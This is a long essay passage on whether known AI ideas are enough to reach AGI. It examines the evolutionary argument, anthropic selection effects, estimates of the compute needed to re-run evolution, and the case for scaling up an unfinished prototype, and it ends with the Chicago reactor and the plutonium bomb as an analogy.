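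The second argument is more relevant to the sufficiency claim because it uses a method that researchers already have. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs and scores each one with a test called a fitness function. It then fills the next generation with altered copies of the programs that scored best. Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument from evolutionary algorithms as follows:

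1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant natural selection in humanity's past.

People will therefore be able to evolve human-level intelligence on a computer. If today's evolutionary algorithms could do this on a realistic budget, the sufficiency claim would be true.

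### The observation selection effect

Both arguments need the premise that human intelligence is not hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that it evolved on Earth may be very weak evidence for this premise. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or workable designs might be so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced it, because planets where intelligence did not evolve have no one to notice. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

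The observable universe has far fewer than 10^1000 planets, so in the second case it would almost certainly contain no civilisation. But the whole universe may be vastly larger or infinite, in which case a few civilisations would exist somewhere, each through extraordinary luck. *Observer selection effects* lists some of the forms this luck could have taken on Earth, including a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets and an extremely unlikely chemical coincidence that produced the first cells.

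This problem does not affect most of what evolution produced. Shulman compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. Suppose one theory predicts that 1% of planets have animals with sonar, and another predicts 90%. Finding sonar on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1, since a civilisation could easily have arisen on a planet without it. Intelligence is different because no civilisation could have arisen without it. The presence of both on Earth therefore does not show that they were about equally hard to evolve.

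### Two rules for observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. One rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is that people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Another, the Self-Indication Assumption, is that people should also treat their own existence as evidence for theories that predict more observers.

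Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes up in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling alone, heads and tails start out equally likely. If the person then finds a number between 1 and 10 on the door, the probability of heads rises to 100/101, because everyone sees such a number after heads and only 1% do after tails.

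With self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Finding a low number then makes tails 100 times less likely relative to heads, so the two become equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling gives no reason to prefer either the theory that intelligence evolves easily or the theory that it is hard to evolve, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of the easy theory by about 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers. Even if all the other evidence made the hard theory a trillion trillion times as probable, self-indication would still favour the easy theory by a factor of about 10^976.

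This would settle the matter only for people who accept the rule. Shulman and Bostrom note that the rule leads to a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives a finite positive probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist.

Self-indication is also of limited help to engineers. If intelligence evolved very quickly and very often, few civilisations would appear as late as ours did and see no neighbours in their galaxy. Self-indication therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. If intelligence evolved on one planet in a million, it would be easy compared with one in 10^1000, but evolving it on a computer might still require simulating a million planets.

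### Octopuses and crows

People who use self-sampling alone need evidence that the existence of observers doesn't guarantee. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. Any civilisation will find intelligence among its own ancestors, but not necessarily among its distant relatives.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The human and crow lineages separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving this level of intelligence was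 probably not exceedingly hard once the wormlike ancestor existed.

This leaves several ways luck could have mattered. The ancestor's neurons might have been a rare development, or the ancestor might have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins that a common ancestor already had. An octopus brain may also work in a way that can't develop much further, just as nobody can extend a chess program into a general intelligence.

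The lineages may also have shared some later luck. Some older data on fossil brains suggest that the brains of land animals stopped growing relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and started again only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs were holding intelligence back, the extinction allowed it to evolve in crows and elephants as well as humans, so these cases are not independent evidence. This argument applies less clearly to the octopus, because the extinction may have affected sea life differently.

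None of these animals reached the human level, but a selection effect also makes it uncertain whether this means the last step is hard. The first species to build a technological civilisation tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals extinct, so it would usually find itself alone even if the last step were easy.

### The timing of hard steps

Earth may remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so intelligence appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the habitable period. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would probably have appeared much earlier. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the typical time needed to evolve intelligence could be anything from far less than a planet's habitable period to far more. Since its late appearance on Earth counts against the short times, he concluded that the typical time is probably far more than the habitable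 period, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence.

Carter's model also limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Hanson illustrates the model with a person who has an hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and only successful attempts become known. In those attempts, the three hardest locks take about the same time, because the attempt would have failed if any of them had taken long. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would open in about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

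A "hard step" in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If a planet completes all of them before its time runs out, the chance that it does so within the first four-fifths is therefore about 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
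| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven rare innovations on the way to human intelligence. Few, if any, of them can be recent. If there were seven and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the other six could have happened at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of those six happened in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor is then below 1%. A system with a chimpanzee's general intelligence might therefore be at most one rare innovation away from having a human's, so Shulman warns that human-level AI might follow chimp-level AI with little notice.

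But the model limits only the number of hard steps and not how hard each one was. Earth's dates are evidence against a long series of unlikely steps, but they fit very well with a single step that succeeds on one planet in 10^1000.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, and the self-sampling assumption perhaps supports it moderately. Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic about the evolution of clever animals from early nervous systems than about the origin of neurons or the last step to humans. That middle stage may matter most to AI designers, because they don't need to create cells.

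### The cost of running evolution again

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much is needed by counting neurons. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), the total is 10^24 neurons. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

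A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one second of activity, so simulating all 10^25 neurons in real time would take 10^28 operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years. Simulating a billion years in one year would mean running a billion times faster than real time, which would take 10^37 operations per second.

This figure depends heavily on how detailed the model is. Simulating an electrically realistic neuron takes 1.2 million operations per second, and more detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Models that treat groups of neurons as units take 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple neuron model. The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, but the low end seems to be an error, because the stated inputs give about 10^34.

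When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI had projected that by July it would match 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs around 10^15 operations per second on the low-precision arithmetic typical of AI. At that size, Colossus 2 would perform about 10^21 operations per second. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that all the world's AI chips together had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January, or about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second.

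A simulation at 10^37 operations per second would therefore need about 10^16 data centres the size of Colossus 2. On chips that perform a trillion operations per joule, it would use about a fortieth of the sun's power output.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a lower estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI (AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's). Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs roughly 10^4 operations per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, their brains would together perform 10^25 operations per second, or 10^41 operations over about 10^16 seconds of evolution.

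Cotra's figure of 10^41 operations is a total for the whole run, whereas 10^37 is a rate per second. A year at that rate comes to about 3 × 10^44 operations, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 would need about three trillion years at full speed to perform 10^41.

Cotra gave only a 10% probability to the hypothesis that training transformative AI would take about as much compute as evolution. But she thought it about 90% likely that this amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020. This amount is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the compute budget in Kokotajlo's thought experiment.

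### Later corrections to the estimate

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected later criticisms of the 10^41 figure. One is that it includes the computation for simulating brains but not the world they live in. Running a world as simple as the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 operations, and a simulation like those used for the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29, both tiny next to 10^41. But each figure is for a single modest simulation, and a *Minecraft* world is too small to hold 10^21 worms. At the other extreme, one blogger estimated that simulating every relevant atom would take 10^60 operations.

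Ege Erdil, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, estimated how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could power in principle, then allowed for waste and for energy that did nothing for evolution. He arrived at about 10^45 operations over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of real bodies and brains, which lowered the total to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. This is a useful check on Cotra's count of brain activity. But as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself, so the sunlight doesn't set a limit on what repeating evolution would take.

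Erdil also tried to correct for the possibility that Earth was lucky. In Hanson's model, a civilisation that expands through space arises on only about one planet in 10^20, after roughly six hard steps. One much longer simulation could make up for those odds without simulating 10^20 planets, which would be infeasible. With six hard steps, the chance of success grows as the sixth power of the time available, so a run about 2,000 times as long would be 10^20 times as likely to succeed. With only three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long. Erdil put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the estimate to as much as 10^47.

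He also argued that it might be zero. If all the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years, and hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart, that period probably contains no hard steps. This argument is weaker than the other because the model allows one hard step at the very end, which could be human intelligence.

### Whether artificial evolution would work

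Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that a large enough artificial evolution would eventually find AGI, but thinks that building a world in which evolution keeps producing new things would take significant new ideas and a huge engineering effort. A first attempt would most likely produce nothing interesting, because the simulated creatures would never get far beyond what their designers built in. Developers could respond by simulating the physics in more detail, or by trying thousands of different worlds until one worked, but either would require even more computation when the amount needed is already far too high.

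Jennifer Lin's criticism, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, supports this point. Evolution could vary far more than the connection strengths in a fixed network. Brains differ in how their parts connect and feed back to one another, and their structure changes during an animal's life. Lin thinks researchers don't yet know how to specify such a large space of designs. If so, their existing evolutionary algorithm lacks an important part of the method that produced humans.

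The usual reply is that engineers can avoid most of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on things they don't need, such as cell chemistry and the arms race between parasites and immune systems. In dangerous surroundings it often favoured fast breeding over intelligence, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests that get harder step by step. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, with no good way to tell which. Starting from 10^37 operations per second, a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would still require 100 billion copies of Colossus 2, and a reduction of 10 would require a million. A reduction of 25 would require only a thousandth of a single H100.

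Cotra takes existing AI as evidence that AGI could be developed with far less computation than evolution used. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* at a high level, with about 10^23 operations. On her estimates, the brains of all animals performed that many operations in less than a second, yet a second of evolution produces nothing comparable. But AlphaStar owed its efficiency to backpropagation, which evolution did not use, and to the skill of the human players it began by imitating, who were themselves products of evolution.

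Benson-Tilsen's second objection is that shortcuts may remove whatever made evolution work. For example, developers who want creatures that reason might build an artificial world containing only puzzles. If human intelligence grew out of dealing with rivals, partners and children, those creatures might become excellent at the puzzles and then stop improving. To know which parts of evolution they could safely remove, developers would already need to understand something about how intelligence arises.

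The third objection is that simulating evolution would take too long. Each generation depends on the one before, so extra computers can't run them all at once. Suppose a simulation updates each neuron every thousandth of a simulated second. To simulate a billion years in one year, it would have to make 10^12 updates in a row every second, but a chip's clock ticks only about 3 × 10^9 times a second. Even at one update per tick, far faster than any large simulation could manage, the run would take more than 300 years. If Earth was lucky and the run had to be 2,000 times as long, it would take more than 600,000 years.

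Engineers could save time by testing each creature for a few simulated minutes instead of a lifetime. This would probably work for reflexes or vision, but it might fail for abilities whose benefits take years to appear, such as learning a trade or raising children. Human intelligence may have evolved largely for such abilities. Benson-Tilsen expects that there are clever ways to shorten the process, but counts them as conceptual progress too.

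### Search in place of insight

The critics and the optimists may therefore agree more than they seem to. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it. Unless intelligence arose on Earth by extraordinary luck, evolution also suggests that a finite search could find it again, using far fewer than the 10^301 operations that AIXI's bounded version would need for one decision. But evolution took something like 10^41 operations of brain activity and a billion years, in a world that nobody had to build.

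Evolution gives us good reason to believe that enormous search can replace insight, but little reason to believe that AGI needs no more insight. A developer limited to 10^27 operations has to use about fourteen orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did. Some reductions come from ordinary engineering, such as using a smaller population. Other reductions come from ideas as large as any in the history of AI, such as backpropagation, which replaces an evolutionary algorithm's random changes with calculated ones. We can't tell from the fact that humans evolved whether existing ideas are enough for this.

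## What a single prototype can prove

A machine made from known ideas could show what engineers can build with them, which neither the brain nor evolution can show, because nobody designed the brain. The sufficiency claim is that at least one design built from known ideas would reach AGI within the budget, so a single success would prove the claim. To refute it, someone would have to show that every such design fails, and nobody can try them all. If ten companies each spend $10 billion and none gets AGI, an eleventh may still find a better way to combine the same ideas. Only an argument that covers every design could rule this out, like the one van Rooij and colleagues attempted for learning from human behaviour.

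A successful prototype shows only that the ideas known when it was finished were enough. If a team starts in 2027 with known methods, gets stuck, discovers a new way to store memories and finishes an AGI in 2030, its success doesn't show that the ideas known in 2027 were enough.

A finished AGI would also come too late to help a forecaster. A prototype that falls short of AGI but seems to need only scaling would be more useful.

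### The argument from an unfinished prototype

To get from such a prototype to the sufficiency claim, its defenders need four premises:

1. The prototype contains every ingredient that AGI needs.
2. Its failings shrink as developers scale it up.
3. This improvement does not level off before the system reaches AGI.
4. Developers can get the compute and data that this takes.

If all four premises are true, so is the sufficiency claim. But someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give that claim only a 41% chance.

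The premise that the prototype has all the ingredients needs its own support, though it may look redundant because a system that would improve all the way to AGI can't be missing any. Nobody can observe a prototype at a scale that nobody has reached, and people expect it to keep improving because they think it already has all the ingredients.

Without such reasons, the argument repeats an old mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) notes that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this mistake the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

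### Whether every ingredient is there

No list exists of everything intelligence requires, so it is hard to check a prototype for missing ingredients. An audience member at a debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski compared the situation to whack-a-mole. A critic names a shortcoming of LLMs, an optimist suggests a way around it, and the critic names another. The audience member argued that after several rounds, the optimist should expect further shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet.

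Demski replies that AI developers can fail and try again, so they don't need a complete theory in advance and can keep fixing problems until none are left. This is a good reason to expect AGI eventually, but it doesn't show that the prototype contained every ingredient, because one of those fixes could turn out to be a new idea as important as backpropagation.

Benson-Tilsen argues that "the right paradigm" can mean almost nothing, so a defender can't show that only details remain by saying that the prototype belongs to it. Any AGI that runs on a computer will be a computer program, so the theory of computation from the 1930s was also the right paradigm. That theory was real progress, but it left nearly everything about the program undecided. Similarly, the first AGI might use deep learning in every component even if deep learning doesn't fully explain how to build it.

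The best defence is that developers don't have to install the ingredients separately, because training can produce them. Nobody programs the rules of grammar into an LLM. If an ability already appears in a weak form, training can produce it, and scaling may make it stronger. Demski thinks creativity is such an ability, and cites an experiment in which researchers trained LLMs on a function's inputs and outputs without telling them how it was defined. The models could sometimes write out the function's code.

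Benson-Tilsen thinks the experiment tests the wrong thing, because the models already had the concepts they needed to describe the function and only had to connect them to a new label. A child does something harder by forming the concept of a chair largely independently and learning the word afterwards. Better scores on the same test wouldn't show whether the models used a weak form of creativity or a different ability altogether, because that depends on how the models work.

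### Whether the failings shrink

A system's average score can rise while its most important failings remain. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy to check and the other half are messy, and a prototype fails 40% of each. Scaling reduces its failure rate on the easily checked tasks to 10% but doesn't affect the messy ones. The overall failure rate falls from 40% to 25%, which looks like steady progress towards AGI. But even if the prototype passed every easily checked task, it would still fail 20% of the test.

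Forecasters who follow AI closely see a gap of this kind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI systems would complete half of some software tasks that take a person years or even decades, but only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the expected task length was closer to hours or days. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

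Extra training can even make some failings worse. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but again not at every task. Cheng and colleagues conclude that success in the training domain doesn't reliably predict success elsewhere.

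A defender can reply that this is a problem with the choice of training tasks, which developers control. If a model gets worse at planning while it learns mathematics, they can add planning problems, which is ordinary engineering. The models were also small by current standards, and larger ones may keep more of their other skills. This reply works well for failings that developers can name and score, but less well for messy tasks, which are often messy because nobody can easily tell whether the system did them well.

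### Whether improvement levels off

A coming plateau can be hard to spot while a prototype is still improving quickly. For example, a prototype might fail 40% of a set of tasks after training on 10^25 operations and 32% after 10^26, when AGI requires a failure rate of 5%. These results fit the hypothesis that every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining failures. They fit equally well the hypothesis that each increase removes two-fifths of the failures above a floor of 20%, which scaling can never reduce.

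| Training compute | Failures with no floor | Failures with a floor of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 40% | 40% |
| 10^26 | 32% | 32% |
| 10^27 | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| 10^28 | 20.5% | 24.3% |

The two hypotheses make the same predictions for the existing data. At 10^27 operations their predictions differ by 1.6 percentage points, and on a test of 1,000 tasks chance typically moves the result by 1.4 points. A developer would probably have to spend 100 times as much as on the latest model to find out which hypothesis was right.

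Researchers have had some success at predicting where a curve will level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

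Here R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it reaches 40% when C equals M and 56% when C is nine times M. Further compute can add at most four more points.

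In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. They also found that different training recipes level off at different levels of performance, and that a recipe that leads with little compute can fall behind with more. But they tested on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues found that such predictions are more reliable for some tasks and training mixtures than for others.

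These results also show why a plateau need not mean that an idea is missing. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding error was therefore part of the problem, but someone who had seen only the lower curve might have concluded that the method had reached a fundamental limit. Larger models also had higher ceilings, so a plateau in one kind of scaling may disappear with another.

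Human data can also limit what a model can do, and Demski describes two changes in training method that have raised this limit. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training on human feedback raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to whatever a program can test. In domains with such problems, the limit can be far above human ability.

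This history supports both sides. Each method had a limit, as a critic would expect, but both times developers found a way past it within a few years. A forecaster defending the sufficiency claim today can count all three methods as known. For tasks that no program can check, though, human judgement may still be the limit, and raising that limit again might take another idea.

### Whether the compute and data exist

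Even if the table's no-floor hypothesis is true, the prototype might not lead to AGI. To reach a failure rate of 5%, it would need about 2 × 10^34 operations, or 200 million times the compute of the larger existing model. If training compute grew fourfold every year, this would take almost 14 years. Demski doubts that the recent growth in spending can continue beyond 2030 unless something extreme happens. Better efficiency could reduce the compute needed, but if that requires a large new idea, the prototype no longer supports the sufficiency claim.

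Data may be the harder limit for long tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained their models in 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. If a developer used the same procedure to teach a system to run month-long projects, training would take almost 17 years, even with all 8,192 attempts in each step running at the same time. A faster computer would speed up writing code, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for customers, suppliers or a laboratory experiment.

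Benson-Tilsen draws a related contrast between AI training and evolution, which selected for whatever helped an animal over its whole life. A small genetic change whose benefit took 20 years to appear could spread as easily as one that helped within half a second. AI training mostly selects for success on short tasks with clear results.

The usual reply is that long projects consist of short tasks. A system that plans well for an hour, checks its work and keeps good notes may be able to run a month-long project without having trained on one. Human managers also learn their job from only a few dozen projects. But they can do so because they learn a great deal from each one, which is one of the abilities critics think LLMs lack.

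### Borrowed success

A prototype may succeed because of something it takes from people and cannot supply itself. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a search engine, which can return an excellent poem within a second. This might amaze someone who didn't know that it had only found a poem that a poet had written. Making the search engine faster would not bring it any closer to writing one.

A prototype can also borrow intelligence from its engineers through hand tuning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes an engineer who solves a task from an IQ test and writes the solution into a program. The program then passes, but the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. Similarly, work on chess programs produced chess-playing machines and knowledge of how to build them, but neither carried over to anything except similar board games.

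A success that depends on borrowed ideas still has value, because people borrow too. Physicists would make little progress if each had to rediscover calculus. The important question is whether there is enough to borrow for the system to reach AGI. Human text contains plenty of explanations of known mathematics, so a model can learn to explain it. The text contains much less about how mathematicians made their discoveries. Benson-Tilsen points out that nearly all mathematicians leave out their false starts and half-formed ideas, most of which they couldn't write down if they tried. A model that learns only from finished proofs might therefore learn to write proofs without learning how people find new concepts.

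Demski agrees that scaling won't turn an LLM into a simulation of the brains of the people who wrote its training text, but expects models to develop useful habits of their own. Training on hard theorems, for example, could reward a model for inventing an abstraction that helps with a particular problem. The model would then start from human text but no longer need people to supply each further step.

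Whether hand tuning counts against the sufficiency claim depends partly on the definition of AGI. Suppose a prototype can learn any profession, but only after 20 engineers spend three months adapting it. Covering 1,000 professions would take 5,000 engineer-years, which a large company could afford. This adaptation is ordinary engineering if AGI means good performance on a fixed list of jobs. But if AGI must also be able to learn an unfamiliar job by itself, as a capable person can, the engineers are supplying an ability the prototype lacks.

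### Extendible methods

A prototype needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He introduces the term to argue that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human. If people reach the human level by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it, which will produce a more intelligent system.

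Not every method of creating intelligence is extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a perfect emulation of an average person's brain would be only as intelligent as that person.

Brain emulation could therefore lead to AGI without being extendible beyond it. A company with accurate copies of capable people in every profession could cover the full range of human cognitive tasks, but it might not know how to make anything more intelligent than its best copy. Chalmers thinks emulation would probably still help indirectly. Emulated researchers on fast hardware could search for a better method, and scientists could modify the emulations or use them to learn how the brain works.

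Chalmers expects machine learning, artificial evolution and direct programming to be extendible, because developers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or the process that trains it. He allows that a critic could object that human intelligence might be at or near a maximum, or that there might be no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds these possibilities implausible but doesn't rule them out.

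An unfinished prototype's method also has to be extendible, from the prototype's current level to AGI. Emulating a mouse brain might meet this condition, because the next steps would be better scanners and bigger computers, even though emulation isn't extendible beyond the human level. A chess program would not meet it, even if developers could keep improving its chess forever. Chalmers's definition of an extendible method includes being easy to improve, so a forecaster who simply assumes that a prototype's method is extendible assumes most of what its defenders need to prove.

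### "Nothing is blocking us" and "we just need X"

People often defend the sufficiency claim by saying that earlier systems had obvious obstacles and that researchers have now removed them. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge holds weight because somebody worked out how to build it, not merely because nothing stops it. If an engineer has a complete design that needs only a stronger cable, inventing that cable makes the bridge possible. But people who say that nothing blocks AGI usually don't have such a design for it.

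Kokotajlo answers that some things do succeed by default, as long as nothing gets in the way. Animal breeders produced faster horses and woollier sheep for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They chose which animals to mate, and the offspring grew on their own. If training a neural network is like breeding, developers can make networks more intelligent without understanding intelligence.

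Benson-Tilsen accepts the point about breeding but thinks AI developers lack the breeder's main advantage. A breeder starts with animals that evolution has already optimised for hundreds of millions of years, and only has to select among variations that mostly work. AI developers train networks that start from random numbers. If they could mutate and recombine brain emulations instead, they would be in a similar position, and Benson-Tilsen would expect AGI substantially sooner.

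A defender of LLMs could say that pretraining on human writing provides the missing stock, and that reinforcement learning then selects from it much as a breeder selects among animals. Some of Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account, because training Qwen on mathematics narrowed the range of strategies it used. They gave it 240 questions before and after the training, collected 16 answers to each, and sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

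About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Selection among existing strategies could therefore explain much of the improvement. How much selection can achieve depends on what the original model learned from human writing, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that this writing contains enough of the process behind human thought.

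Another version of the "no blockers" argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that somebody will succeed unless something makes it impossible. Benson-Tilsen grants that this is partly true, but thinks people make an accounting mistake when they use it to show that no ideas are missing, because they count discoveries that somebody is expected to make as discoveries already made.

A related argument is that "we just need X", where X is one remaining ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. In self-play, a system improves by competing with itself, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi without studying human games. The system's opponent improves as it does, so it never runs out of practice at a suitable level of difficulty. Someone might conclude that AI can now learn anything, because self-play has removed the need for human data.

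Benson-Tilsen objects that having one form of self-play doesn't mean having the most powerful form. AlphaZero played games with fixed rules against a copy of itself. Children who play together invent games, argue about the rules, change roles and find out what other people want. Species evolved in competition with one another, in an environment that they also changed. All of these are self-play in some sense, but the success of children's play and evolution doesn't show that AlphaZero's version can do the same things. For the same reason, a paper that demonstrates "continual learning" on a small network may leave most of the problem unsolved.

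Demski is more hopeful about weak first versions, since the first aeroplanes and cars were also poor and people improved them step by step. Demski also thinks the comparison with bridges proves too little, because although a pile of steel doesn't turn into a bridge by itself, a bridge becomes much more likely when many people are trying to build one. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from the bridge example that AGI must be far away. But it doesn't settle the sufficiency claim, which is about whether the builders already know enough or will have to learn more on the way.

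### The Chicago reactor and the plutonium bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how a prototype can settle one claim and leave a closely related one open. Its scientists wanted to use large reactors to make plutonium for a bomb. The physicist Enrico Fermi first built a small experimental reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. According to the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*, it contained almost 400 tons of graphite, over six tons of uranium metal and 34 tons of uranium oxide. It had no cooling system or radiation shield.

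When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The average size of each generation of neutrons relative to the one before is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team slowly pulled neutron-absorbing rods out of a reactor until k reached 1.0006. The reactor ran for 28 minutes at about half a watt before the team put a rod back to stop it.

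Half a watt was useless as a source of power, but it proved that people could start, sustain and stop a nuclear chain reaction with materials they already had. The value of k was only slightly above 1, but a reaction with any k above 1 sustains itself. Fermi could also predict the results from theory. He checked the measurements against his calculations as the last rod came out in stages, and announced in advance which movement would make the reaction self-sustaining.

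The experiment did not prove that a reactor would work at full scale. The first production reactor at Hanford in Washington State had a planned output of 250 million watts, half a billion times that of the Chicago reactor. Soon after it started, it shut itself down, recovered and shut down again. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the reaction was producing xenon-135, which absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. When the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could begin again. The Chicago reactor, running at half a watt, had produced far too little xenon for anyone to notice. DuPont, which built the Hanford reactor, had installed many extra tubes over the objections of scientists who thought its engineers too cautious. Loading those tubes with uranium supplied enough extra neutrons to keep the reaction going.

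The reactor didn't prove anything about how to build the bomb, either. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another, so that together they were large enough to explode. Scientists at first thought this would work for both uranium and plutonium, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023). They treated implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a small piece of material from all sides, as a low-priority fallback.

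The early tests of plutonium used samples from a laboratory in California. Atomic Archive's *Fat Man* notes that plutonium from reactors was less pure. It contained plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and most of the energy would be lost. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. In the Department of Energy's words, implosion changed from "an intriguing possibility into a difficult necessity", though at the time it seemed unlikely to work.

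The laboratory reorganised around implosion, and new problems kept appearing. In January 1945 technicians left a piece of plutonium metal to cool, and overnight it warped, cracked and split in two. The implosion design worked in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, two and a half years after the success in Chicago.

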